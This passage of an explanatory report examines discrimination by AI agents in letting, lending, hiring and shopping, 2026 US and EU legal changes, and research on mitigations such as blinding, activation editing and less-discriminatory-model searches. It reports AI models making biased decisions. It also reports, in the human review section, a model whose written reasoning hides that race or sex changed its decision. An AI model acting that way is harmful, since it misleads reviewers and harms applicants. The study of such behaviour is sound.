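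The FTC followed in August 2026, voting 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims in any context, although it says it will still bring disparate-treatment cases against lenders. It also modified earlier settlements with two car-dealer groups and a person formerly linked to a third.

In January, the housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and leaving the subject to the courts. That proposal was still not final in August, when HUD made a second proposal, about organisations that receive its funding. A September 2025 memo had already changed HUD's enforcement to give priority to intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.

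### The government's reasons and the critics'

The government's main argument is that disparate-impact liability pushes companies to discriminate. Its best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about the fire department in New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that throwing them out was itself unlawful discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers can feel safe only if they balance their workforce by race.

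According to the Office of Legal Counsel, even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If an audit finds that a hiring agent rejects too many Black applicants and the employer retrains it until the gap closes, a rejected White applicant could cite the Office's reasoning in a lawsuit. The employer would be safer if it could show that it removed a factor the agent used because that factor didn't predict performance. This is also a reply to the government's argument, because dropping a useless requirement doesn't treat anyone differently by race.

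The FTC also objects to estimating race from surnames and addresses, which investigators often do when they lack data on race. It cites criticism that this method has high error rates for minorities. The objection is fair, but US rules generally stop lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. Without estimates, it would be almost impossible to tell whether a model for car loans or credit cards disadvantages a racial group.

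Critics reply that Congress, courts and regulators of both parties accepted disparate impact in lending for fifty years. NCLC points out that Congress modelled the credit law on the Supreme Court's approach to employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the theory. In 2015 the Court also accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because of that Act's wording. It forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race, which refers to a result. The credit law has no similar phrase, so the government's reading of the text is more plausible for credit than for housing. The history favours the critics on both laws.

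Another argument is practical and specific to AI. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, warns that software can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable for such rejections. The FTC answers that judges are experienced at seeing through false excuses for intentional discrimination. That experience helps when a manager is hiding a motive, but not when nobody intended to discriminate.

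### What individuals and states can still enforce

None of these steps repeals a statute. The June opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate-impact cases under Title VII, as the law firm points out in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). It expects employers to borrow the opinion's arguments in court. The position differs by market:

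| Law | Federal position | Who can still claim disparate impact under it |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Opinion of June 2026 narrows the test | Workers and applicants |
| Fair Housing Act (homes and mortgages) | Proposal to delete the housing department's rules | Tenants, buyers and borrowers |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (all credit) | Rule in force since July 2026 rejects it | Borrowers, if a court disagrees with the rule |
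| Title VI (programmes with federal money) | Justice Department's rules deleted it in December 2025; HUD proposes the same | Nobody, where an agency has deleted its rule |
| FTC Act (consumer protection) | FTC will bring no such claims | Nobody |

Deleting a rule matters most under Title VI, because a 2001 Supreme Court decision limited private claimants to cases of intentional discrimination and left disparate impact to the agencies. If HUD's proposal becomes final, a tenant will no longer be able to rely on Title VI when a federally funded housing authority's screening agent has a disparate impact, although she may still have a claim under the Fair Housing Act.

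For credit, much depends on how courts treat the CFPB's new reading of the law. HUD stresses in its proposal that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. That helps HUD explain why its old rules are unnecessary, but it also means that judges don't have to defer to the CFPB's reading.

The loss of federal investigators may matter more than the changes in legal doctrine, because an agency, unlike an individual, can demand a company's records before deciding whether to sue. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has stopped investigating claims of disparate impact, and that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases".

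Some states have said they will fill the gap. In September 2026 the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, issued joint guidance on housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (NFHA, 2026). Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* states that intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact both remain unlawful, and that neither the president nor an agency can change this by order or memo. The guidance creates no new rights, but it warns companies that these states will keep bringing cases.

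Some state laws also go further than federal law. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in 2026, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may be unlawful under state law. NCLC finds a credit discrimination statute in every state except Mississippi, though some cover only intentional discrimination. Borrowers' protection against biased lending models therefore depends increasingly on where they live. A national lender may find it simplest to meet the strictest state's standard, unless it fears that correcting a racial gap will itself lead to a discrimination claim.

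### When a firm's agent discriminates

The agent that turns Ruth down may be the work of three companies: a developer that trained the language model, a vendor that built a letting product on it, and the letting company that deployed the product and set its goals.

The deployer is the easiest party to hold liable, because the law already applies to landlords, lenders and employers, and delegating a decision doesn't excuse them. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025) applies this principle to automated tools. According to JD Supra, a company can be liable under New Jersey law even if it did not intend to discriminate and a third party developed the algorithm. Lenders must also still send adverse action notices, a requirement the CFPB's rule did not change.

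A vendor's liability depends on how much of the decision the deployer has delegated to it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the judge let claims proceed against a software supplier because employers had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to it. A few years ago, the Justice Department told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening services that use algorithms. CoreLogic was not held liable because the landlord had chosen the criteria for CoreLogic's filter, so the vendor of an agent that sets its own criteria will probably face more claims.

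The developer of a general-purpose model is the hardest party to hold liable. It sells the same model for many uses besides letting, and no landlord has delegated anything to it. New Jersey and New York also forbid aiding and abetting discrimination, but a claimant would probably have to show that the developer knew about the discrimination. A claimant might also argue that a biased model is a defective product, though product liability law mostly covers injury and property damage. The deployer's main remedy is its contract, if it negotiated one that makes the developer or vendor share the cost.

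Starting with the deployer makes sense because Ruth knows which company refused her, and a company that pays for its agent's mistakes will look for a better agent. But a landlord with six flats can't audit a language model, while the developer could correct a fault for every landlord at once. If the developer pays nothing, hundreds of landlords may have to lose in court over the same bias before anyone has a strong reason to fix it. Sharing liability according to who could have found and prevented the problem would create better incentives.

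### When a person's own agent discriminates

Most discrimination laws apply to people who sell, lend, hire or rent out housing. A company that provides a personal agent may do none of these things, even if its agent serves some users worse because of who they are. Whether the law covers the company depends mainly on the market, with better coverage in housing, jobs and credit than in shopping.

The Fair Housing Act already applies to estate agents who steer buyers by race, and an AI agent that leaves flats out of a Black user's search does much the same thing. The provider could argue that the AI agent only gives information and that the user can still search elsewhere, but human estate agents could argue that too. The Act also covers mortgage brokering and access to listing services.

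Title VII defines an employment agency broadly, to include anyone who regularly undertakes to find people opportunities to work for an employer, whether or not they are paid for this service. Mobley could not show that Workday was an employment agency, but Workday screens applicants for employers. An agent that finds vacancies and applies to them for its user fits the definition better. If it qualifies, its provider could be liable for failing to refer women to well-paid jobs. A chatbot that only advises on salary doesn't find anyone work, so a woman who is given a lower salary target than a man would probably have no Title VII claim against its provider, however large the difference.

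Credit law also covers some intermediaries. Regulation B treats a business that regularly refers applicants to lenders, or selects lenders for them, as a creditor under its bans on discrimination and discouragement. This should cover an agent that picks a lender for Ruth. But since July 2026 the regulation has covered only intentional discrimination and discouraging statements. An agent that silently drops the cheapest lender from her list makes no statement, so a claimant would again have to find intent in a model. States set most insurance rules. A company that sells or recommends policies for commission may need a licence as an insurance agent or broker, and its duties would then depend on the state.

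The largest gap in the law is in shopping. The federal law on public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment but not ordinary shops, and it doesn't forbid sex discrimination. An older federal law forbids only intentional racial discrimination in making contracts, including online. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers many kinds of business, though courts disagree about whether it covers a business that exists only online. A woman whose agent recommends more expensive headphones to her than to a man would probably have no federal discrimination claim.

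For a short time the FTC tried to close this gap. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in most of the economy. Some commissioners argued that discrimination was an unfair practice, and one called the law "an important gap-filler". In October 2022 a majority included this theory in a settlement with Passport, a car dealer. The August 2026 statement rejects the theory entirely, even for intentional discrimination, because Section 5 does not mention discrimination. This change received less attention than the end of disparate impact, but Consumer Finance Monitor considers it just as significant. For personal agents it is probably more significant, because Section 5 applied whether or not the provider was a lender, landlord or employer.

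The ban on deception remains. If a provider promises to find each user the best deal and its agent favours sponsors, the FTC or a state can act without proving discrimination. But the company's own promises set the standard, so a provider that promises only "suggestions" can be held to very little. A future FTC could also withdraw the 2026 statement, because it is a policy and not a binding rule.

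State law may offer more protection. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act applies to all business establishments and covers sex, race, disability and several other traits. The Act treats the agent itself as the service, so it doesn't matter that the provider isn't the shop. Claims under the Act still require proof of intent unless they are based on a violation of federal disability law. A provider might also argue that its recommendations are protected speech, but courts have not yet settled how that defence applies to AI.

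The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, requires a human agent to be loyal to the client and take reasonable care. But US law doesn't treat a program as an agent in this sense, so any duty would fall on the company that provides it, and only if that company has agreed to act for the user. Many providers will disclaim any such agreement in their terms of service. If legislators gave providers a duty of loyalty that they couldn't disclaim, Ruth could complain that her agent had served her badly without proving that her disability was the reason. Such a duty would also help against hidden commissions. It would help less against an agent that served every user loyally but estimated that some could get less than others.

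Agency law can also work against the user. If Ruth has her agent choose a subtenant and it rejects applicants with foreign names, she might be liable because she is the one letting the flat, even though she never saw the agent reject them.

### State and city rules on automated decisions

Several states have added rules specifically for automated decisions. Colorado was the first, but it later reversed part of its approach. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination, as Crowell & Moring's *Guidance on Managing the Risks of AI Discrimination* explains. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments.

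A replacement, SB 26-189, became law in 2026 before any of this took effect. It drops the duty of care, the risk programmes and the assessments. It keeps the parts that inform people and let them object, including notice that a company is using the technology, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review. The state's attorney general enforces it.

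The new version is cheaper to comply with, and it would help Ruth if the lender's agent had counted a loan she had already repaid. It helps much less with bias that shows only across many applicants, because no single explanation will reveal it and nobody is required to look for it. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, as do its separate rules for insurers. Connecticut's 2026 law on AI also relies mainly on disclosure for automated employment decisions.

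California has instead applied its existing employment law to automated decisions. Rules in force since October 2025 confirm that the ban on discrimination applies when an employer uses automated systems, and a vendor that performs the employer's hiring functions can count as its agent. A court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how well, so careful testing can help an employer's defence and a lack of testing can support an applicant's claim. Employers must also keep the related records for four years, which may be the most important requirement because claimants can't analyse deleted data. By January 2027, many businesses must also comply with separate privacy rules. These require them to give notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out when software replaces human judgement in important decisions, including those on jobs, loans and housing.

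Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. The federal rule on credit is nearly the opposite, because it depends on whether the proxy was intentional.

New York City's law shows that a testing requirement can achieve little without enforcement. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. This law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. It applies only to tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

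In a 2024 study of 391 employers, researchers found only 18 published audits. The law may not have covered many of the others, but outsiders couldn't tell. The city relied on complaints and received two in the first two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Applicants are unlikely to complain if they don't know that software rejected them.

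These laws do little to regulate personal agents either. They mainly regulate companies that use software to make or influence decisions about people, such as whom to hire. When an agent helps its user choose a flat, it makes a recommendation and the user decides.

### Can Washington override the states?

The Trump administration wants to limit such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in the order he criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws.

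Cancelling a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it alone. The FTC's August statement and HUD's fair housing proposal both expressly leave state and local law in place. Laws written specifically for AI are more exposed to a challenge than general civil rights laws, which apply whether a landlord relies on a person or on software. A state that wants its protections to last may therefore do better to apply its general law to AI, as New Jersey has, than to write a separate AI law.

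### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including recruiting and selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Companies that use the systems must monitor them and tell people when AI is involved in decisions about them. Before using one for credit or for life or health insurance, a company must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Anyone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the company to explain the AI's role in it.

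These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The list also leaves out private letting, home and car insurance, and ordinary shopping.

Under one provision, a company that gives a high-risk purpose to an AI system that wasn't high-risk can take on the developer's duties. An employer that asks a general-purpose agent to rank CVs could become responsible for documentation and risk management that it has no means of providing. This is a stricter answer to the problem of the three companies than US law gives, but the duties may fall on the company that knows least about the model.

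People in the EU have other rights that apply before 2027. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A company can make such decisions only when a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A vendor therefore can't always avoid these rules by pointing out that a bank made the final decision. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that scores tenants or job applicants.

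Equality law comes closest to filling the gap for personal agents. EU directives ban both direct and indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove there was none. This helps when the evidence is inside a company's software. For race and sex, the rules extend beyond employment to goods and services offered to the public, and a personal agent is such a service. If it gives women worse results than men, a claimant could argue that its provider discriminated in supplying the agent, regardless of who sells the headphones. A 2011 court ruling also bars insurers in the EU from charging men and women different premiums for the same cover.

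EU law gives weaker protection against disability and age discrimination. The directive that covers them applies only to work, and a 2008 proposal to extend protection to goods, services and housing never became law. If Ruth lived in the EU, she could rely on that directive against an employer's agent. Her protection against disability discrimination involving her flat, her loan or her own agent would depend largely on the law of the country she lived in.

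## Which safeguards reduce discrimination, and which fail?

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest safeguard and the least reliable. Keeping sensitive facts from the model works better, although it can often infer them from other details. Editing a model's internal numbers worked well in one study of hiring. A firm can also compare several versions of its system and choose a fairer one that is about as accurate as the others. Nearly all the evidence comes from single decisions by language models or from older scoring systems, so applying it to agents that use tools is mostly an inference.

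### Instructions to be fair

In simple tests, a sentence telling a model to ignore race and sex can remove almost all the bias from its hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real employer's. They used real résumés from IT workers, varied the names, and added one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. When the prompt contained little else, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

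The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview decisions rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, although the anti-bias instructions were the same. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps always favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Removing Meta's language about diversity made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering closed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer would therefore find it hard to predict which sentences in a prompt will affect bias.

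Most later tests had similar results. Hoffstedde and colleagues told five models to disregard the name and gender on Japanese résumés, and the average advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points on a ten-point scale, which could be chance. They tried only one wording of the instruction. In mortgage tests, Agarwal and colleagues found that such instructions sometimes widened the gap. One exception is *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which reports that instructions worked significantly better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. But GPT-4o was one of the models that developed a gap when Karvonen and Marks added Meta's details.

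Instructions that narrow the gaps between groups can also distort decisions. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two models on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. Each decision came in eight versions that stated the person's race and sex, and one that mentioned neither. The last version shows what the model decides when it doesn't know them. In Qwen2.5 7B, stating race and sex moved the answer by an average of 1.34 on the log-odds scale. Telling the model to ignore them increased this to 2.49, and asking what it would decide if it didn't know them increased it to 5.46. GPT-4.1 followed the same pattern. This is partly because the instructions often made "yes" more likely for everybody, so a lender that adds one may loosen its credit policy without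 noticing.

Christian and Mazor had more success when they gave a fresh copy of the model a version of the case without race and sex. Both models they tested mostly adopted the copy's answer when it was supplied to them, and no significant group bias remained. When the models were told to ignore race and sex and could consult a copy themselves, they did so in only 24% to 30% of cases, and often left in pronouns that revealed the person's sex. A firm would do better to have ordinary software remove these details and then use the copy's answer directly, since returning to the original model adds nothing useful.

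### Removing sensitive data

Removing names from résumés can lead a model to refuse to evaluate them. When Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced each name with a placeholder, GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the résumés. A hiring system that recorded those refusals as rejections would have turned applicants away because their names had been removed.

A résumé without a name can still reveal the applicant's ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. For example, one version listed Malay and mosque volunteering, and another listed Mandarin and building computers. The models tested could identify both ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. They could identify ethnicity from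 languages alone, but needed the combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies to identify gender.

When 18 models compared each résumé containing added details with the plain version, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian and Malay applicants tended to come last. Some of the details could be relevant to a job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest and Mandarin is useful in much of Singapore's economy. But relevance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tan and colleagues chose advertisements that required no particular language, and the groups ranked similarly across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. The résumés were deliberately stereotyped, however, and real ones would usually give weaker clues about an applicant's group.

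An employer could also delete languages and hobbies, but every deletion removes something an applicant may want considered. A personal agent may need the deleted information to do its job. Ruth's agent can't look for a flat without steps if it has no record that she uses a wheelchair.

### Limiting what each task can use

A purpose limit lets an agent use a fact for one task but not for another. Ruth's agent needs information about the wheelchair to search for flats, but not to compare loans. If the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, it may fail in the same way as other requests to ignore something the model has already read.

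A stronger design limits the information each part of the agent can see. One component reads Ruth's inbox and passes only her income, her debts and the amount she needs to the component that compares loans. The flight tests by Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that this can work, because hiding users' finances nearly eliminated the price gap between rich and poor. The limit must also cover the agent's memory, or a note saved during the search for a flat could turn up in the search for a loan. But the limit can't remove proxies from facts the task needs, so a disability benefit listed as income would still reveal the disability to the loan component.

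### Fixed rules outside the model

Ordinary software can check an agent's action before it takes effect. With a $200 price cap, for example, the payment system refuses any flight above that price, whatever the model infers about the user. In the flight tests, most of the capable models kept to a limit stated in the request, but a software cap also blocks the purchase when a model doesn't.

A letting company could similarly have software offer viewings to everyone who meets a published income requirement, on a first-come, first-served basis, and use the agent only to write the messages. The agent's biases then couldn't affect who gets a viewing.

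Fixed rules cover only what their authors thought of. Under a $200 cap, an agent can still choose a $190 flight for one user and a $95 flight for another. A rule can also be discriminatory itself, such as a requirement to have a full-time job, and software applies it without exceptions.

### Editing the model's internal numbers

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using race and sex at all. Like Tripathy and Buckmann, they compared the model's internal numbers for Black and White people, and they did the same for men and women, to find the direction in which each pair of groups differed. While the model read a résumé, they then changed its numbers at every layer:

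new numbers = old numbers − (position − midpoint) × direction

A text's position is how far it lies along the direction, and the midpoint is halfway between the two groups' average positions. For example, if texts about Black people have an average position of 6 and texts about White people an average of 2 (invented figures), the edit moves every text to 4 and leaves its other numbers unchanged.

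In four open models with realistic prompts, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked when an applicant's college suggested race, although the researchers had found the direction using invented scenarios unrelated to colleges. The side effects were small for most of the models. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points in settings where the model was already fair.

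These are the best results for any change to a language model discussed here, but they come from one study, and no independent team seems to have repeated it. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that removed only about half of the racial bias and transferred poorly between prompts. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a closed model depends on the developer to apply it. The study compared only Black applicants with White applicants and men with women, and did not cover age or disability.

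Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial signal in their mortgage model to particular features, so an edit along one direction may miss part of it. They also made the model consistently biased by retraining fewer than 6,000 of its adjustable numbers, all in one layer. A firm that adapts an edited model to its own business therefore has to test it again. The test should include traits that the edit did not target, because *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

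### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A firm can also build several systems, compare their accuracy and how they treat each group, and choose among them. Lawyers call a system that meets the same business need with less disparate impact a "less discriminatory alternative."

In an invented example, a letting company tests three versions of its agent on 1,000 past tenants whose payment records it knows. System A, now in use, relies on whether the tenant works full time. System B uses total income and length of credit history, and system C uses only references. The gaps are how much less often each system would approve disabled tenants than other tenants, and Black tenants than White tenants.

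| System | Correct predictions | Disability gap | Racial gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 24 points | 4 points |
| B | 85% | 10 points | 12 points |
| C | 80% | 2 points | 3 points |

If the company looks only at disability, B is the obvious choice. It more than halves the disability gap, and the company can't tell whether A or B is more accurate, because with 1,000 tenants, chance could move either accuracy figure by about two points. C has the smallest gaps but would make about 60 more mistakes than A per 1,000 applicants.

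B triples the racial gap, as shown in the last column, and this changes the answer. A likely cause is credit history, which tends to be shorter in some groups. The company should next try a fourth version that uses total income but not credit history. No formula determines which groups to compare or how to weigh one gap against another. A reasonable policy is to reject any version that clearly makes things worse for a protected group and keep looking, though with many small groups some gaps will appear by chance.

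In real lending data, the choice of model can affect both accuracy and the gap in approval rates between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. Accuracy here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A simple model scored 0.734 and approved a disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of others. A neural network scored 0.792, but the ratio fell to 0.58. Giving some past applications more weight in training raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered accuracy by only 0.011. Another correction gave a ratio of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.765, both better than the simple model's.

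Retraining the same kind of model can produce a less discriminatory version, because training involves chance. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained models thousands of times on public data about credit, employment and mortgages. The gap in selection rates across groups often differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst versions, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points.

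### Objections to the search

Lenders object that a search could go on forever, since one more attempt might always find something fairer. Hays and colleagues propose a stopping rule:

stop when (value of a one-point smaller gap) × (expected reduction from one more model) ≤ cost of one more model

The method uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on the expected reduction, and a firm could show this limit to a court. In tests, after about 60 models, each new one added only hundredths of a percentage point, and computing time cost about $0.00004 per model. These models were small and trained on little data. Larger datasets would cost more and probably produce less variation. Testing an agent would cost much more, because each attempt means running a different set of instructions, tools or data sources through hundreds of complete cases.

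A fairer result on past data may also be due to luck. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that it is almost always possible to construct a rule that looks perfectly accurate on one set of past applicants and perfectly equal on another. Such a rule could, for instance, memorise those applicants, and would be useless for new ones. The paper concludes that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory alternative and that courts need a standard of reasonableness. It also proves that finding the best possible system is computationally intractable in general, but argues that this rarely prevents a firm from finding a better one. A firm should check its choice on data it did not use in the search.

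A search for a less discriminatory model can fail even after it finds alternatives. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lender Upstart let an independent monitor examine its lending model, which approved Black applicants significantly less often than White ones. The monitor tried different combinations of inputs and settings, and found alternatives that performed within the margin of uncertainty of Upstart's own measure. Upstart replied that these alternatives would make its model unacceptably inaccurate, and declined to adopt the monitor's approach. The process took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

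Black and colleagues argue that firms should have to search for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one, because they already try many versions to improve accuracy. An applicant who has been refused has neither the data nor the model. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) looks for ways the applicant could still show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

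Firms now face legal risk whether or not they search for a less discriminatory model. Black and colleagues consider the search legally safe because a firm that chooses between models doesn't decide any individual case by race, but they wrote this before the federal changes of 2026. Federal credit rules no longer address less discriminatory alternatives, as the National Consumer Law Center explains, and under the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning a firm that sets out to close a racial gap may face a claim. The fourteen state attorneys general still treat an unnecessary disparate impact as unlawful when a less harmful option is available.

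### Human review

Human reviewers can correct an agent only if they can tell it is wrong, and the agent's explanation often doesn't show this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name suggested another race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Arcuschin and colleagues found similar omissions in loan decisions. Asking for explanations doesn't reliably make a model fairer either. When Tan and colleagues required two or three sentences of reasons, the average gap between the most and least successful groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points, although some models improved.

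A biased recommendation can sway the people who check it, as in the experiments that Roy and colleagues cite, so reviewers should judge at least some cases before seeing the agent's answer. It also helps to show them the model's answer with race and sex hidden. If the two answers differ, reviewers know which case to examine and what to ask.

The reviewer also needs to see the applicants the agent rejected. If, for illustration, an agent rejects 400 applicants, 40 of them wrongly, a reviewer who reads only the shortlist will correct none of these mistakes. Checking 40 random rejections would reveal about four mistakes and show that roughly a tenth of the rejections are wrong. The reviewer needs totals for each group as well, because nobody can detect a two-point gap between groups by reading cases one at a time. None of this helps if the reviewer has thirty seconds per case or needs a manager's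 permission to disagree with the agent.

### Testing the whole agent

Before release, a firm should run paired trials of the complete agent, from the first enquiry to the final action. The trials should use the firm's own instructions, company description and tools, because adding a few lines from a careers page brought bias back in the hiring tests. Testers of a personal agent should use pairs of realistic inboxes and saved memories, and compare what the two users get as well as what the agent tells them.

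The firm should repeat the trials whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, designed an automated audit for this purpose. It classifies each result as a pass, a failure or a matter to investigate. It includes candidates who don't fit the job, because a test with only good candidates can show that a system wrongly rejects some people, but not that it wrongly promotes others. The audit covers a system that ranks résumés, so an agent that searches and sends messages would need a longer test.

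The agent also has to keep records of what it read, which tools it used, what it retrieved from memory, what options it found and which it discarded. These records contain sensitive information, so access should be restricted and they should have an expiry date.

After release, the firm should monitor outcomes for real people, but this can be a slow way to detect discrimination. Suppose a letting company's agent handles 200 enquiries a month, 20 of them from people who mention a disability, and offers about half of all enquirers a viewing. If it offers viewings to the disabled group five points less often, the gap would take nearly two years to become statistically significant. The vendor that supplies the agent to hundreds of landlords could pool their results and detect the gap within weeks.

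People also need a way to correct and appeal decisions. Ruth should be able to see the facts the agent used, correct a loan it wrongly counted, and get a new decision while the flat is still available. The appeal shouldn't go back to the same model with the same information, because it would probably give the same answer. If several people from the same group appeal successfully, that is a reason to run the paired trials again. Appeals can't replace those trials, because people won't appeal a decision about a flat they never heard of.

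### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

A firm can't compare outcomes by race or disability unless it knows, or estimates, who belongs to which group. Black and colleagues say a search for alternatives first requires this information, along with protection for the data and limits on its other uses. The state attorneys general also list data collection among the tools that help organisations ensure fairness. But applicants have good reason to hesitate before telling a landlord about their health, because a leak or a later change of policy could expose them to the discrimination the data was meant to prevent.

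Paired trials avoid part of this conflict because they use invented people, but a firm needs data on real people to find disparate impact.

Estimating group membership avoids asking people but blurs the result. If two groups are equally large and the estimate is wrong for 20% of each, a true gap of 10 points will look like 6, provided that the errors are unrelated to the decisions:

measured gap = (0.8 − 0.2) × true gap

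A firm could then believe that it had met a standard when it hadn't. A better arrangement is to ask applicants to volunteer the information to an independent body, which matches it with the decisions and gives the firm only group totals. The agent never sees the answers. The body must withhold totals for very small groups, because if only one wheelchair user applied in a month, the group total would reveal that person's result. People who volunteer may also differ from those who don't.

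European law gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally allowed developers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Amendments in 2026 extended this exception to other AI systems and to the companies that deploy them. A company must still restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards, and show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The change could help companies test personal shopping agents for bias, since most of these agents are not high-risk. However, it does not require companies to use the data, so a provider can still choose not to check how its agent treats disabled users.
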